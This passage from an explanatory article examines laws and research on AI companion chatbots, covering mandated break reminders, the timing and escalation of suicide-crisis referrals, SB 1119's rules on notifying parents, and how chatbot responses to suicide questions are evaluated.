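Both sides could be right about different users, and better timing would meet part of the objection. Attachment probably grows over days or weeks, so a reminder 20 minutes earlier should work equally well. New York and SB 243 both require a notice "at least every three hours", which sets only a maximum gap. An operator could therefore use bounded deferral, looking for a lull after two and a half hours and showing the notice at the three-hour legal limit if none had come.

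If the user is distressed when they reach the limit, the notice could mention human support, for example by offering to help them contact a friend or a crisis line. To test whether this reduces harm, researchers could randomly assign users notices with different wording and timing, then measure whether they kept talking, contacted other people, and felt better or worse.

### When should a crisis line appear?

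Crisis referrals depend on what the user says, not on the length of the conversation. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (Public.Law) requires an AI companion to refer a user to crisis services when it detects an expression of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. SB 243 has a similar requirement for users of all ages. Neither law specifies whether the referral must come first in the reply.

The US crisis line 988's public campaign, #BeThe1To, advises people to ask someone directly whether they are thinking about suicide, listen, help keep them safe, connect them with support and follow up. This advice is for people rather than chatbots, but it suggests that a referral should be part of a supportive conversation. A chatbot that responds to a painful disclosure with only a phone number may seem to be ending the conversation, but if it waits half an hour to give the number, the person may leave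 without it.

At the first clear sign of suicidal thoughts, a chatbot can acknowledge what the person said and ask whether they are in immediate danger, while the software shows a crisis line beside the chat. The conversation stays in view, and the person can use the number at any time. If someone writes only "I can't do this any more", the chatbot should ask directly what they mean, because they could be talking about giving up on an essay or ending their life.

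Showing the same crisis line number after every message would probably teach people to ignore it, but a single referral isn't enough for someone whose danger continues or grows. According to Tobey and colleagues, Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require operators to have escalation procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law also requires "additional intervention", based on clinical best practices, for people who continue to express suicidal thoughts after a referral.

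The second response should therefore offer something the first did not. The chatbot could ask whether the person tried the crisis line, or offer a button that connects them directly. OpenAI says ChatGPT's responses range from sharing local crisis resources and encouraging users to contact a professional or someone they trust to emergency help in the most serious cases.

SB 1119 sets a more specific rule for children. When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child direct access to a crisis helpline. It may notify the parent only if this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child it is doing so. The text lets operators use the helpline instead of alerting parents, although Lecher reports that they must alert parents whenever a chatbot detects a threat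 of self-harm.

The new time limits could conflict with these duties. If a 15-year-old mentions suicide after 58 minutes, a lockout at 60 minutes would end the conversation when the child most needs a response. The provision on time limits has no exception for crises, although the law also requires timely support within the service. Operators should at least keep the crisis response and the helpline connection available after ordinary chat stops.

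Tests of chatbots can show whether a reply is safe without showing whether it came at the right moment. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated the risk of answering each question. ChatGPT and Claude did not directly answer the highest-risk questions, but the chatbots did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. Because each question was asked separately, the test gives little evidence about when to offer help in a developing conversation.

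Researchers could test timing by placing the same disclosure about suicide after 5, 100 and 500 messages and recording how soon the chatbot offered help. The simulated user could also reject the first referral and mention suicide again later. Clinicians could then judge whether the chatbot listened, whether it responded more strongly when the danger grew, and whether its safeguards weakened in the way OpenAI described.

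### Is three hours the right interval?

None of this evidence shows that conversations become harmful at three hours or that a reminder works best then. SB 243 gives no reason for choosing three hours. The slot machine message was timed by games played, not hours, and Washington uses one hour for minors and three for adults. California replaced its three-hour reminder for minors with a one-hour limit in less than a year, but the trials offer no clearer support for one hour.

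A late reminder also misses people who have already left. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 harmful conversations last at least one hour and 100 last at least three. If 1.39% of people stopped when they saw the reminder, as in the better gambling result, a reminder at one hour would end five or six of these conversations, and a reminder at three hours would end one or two. But the earlier reminder would also interrupt many more harmless conversations, and people who saw it more often might respond to it less.

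A fixed interval still has some value as a backstop, because regulators can easily check it and it doesn't depend on a model's ability to recognise distress. An operator can show a reminder by the end of the interval and interrupt earlier when the user's words give a reason to.

SB 1119 may lead to better evidence. Operators must have independent audits by 2029, or before launch if their chatbot comes out later, and auditors must describe any tests of whether the operators' protections work. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't have to comply until 2032. The full reports will generally remain confidential, but operators must publish summaries. To help anyone choose an interval between reminders, operators would need to report whether people took a break and what happened when they came back, not just whether the reminder appeared on time.
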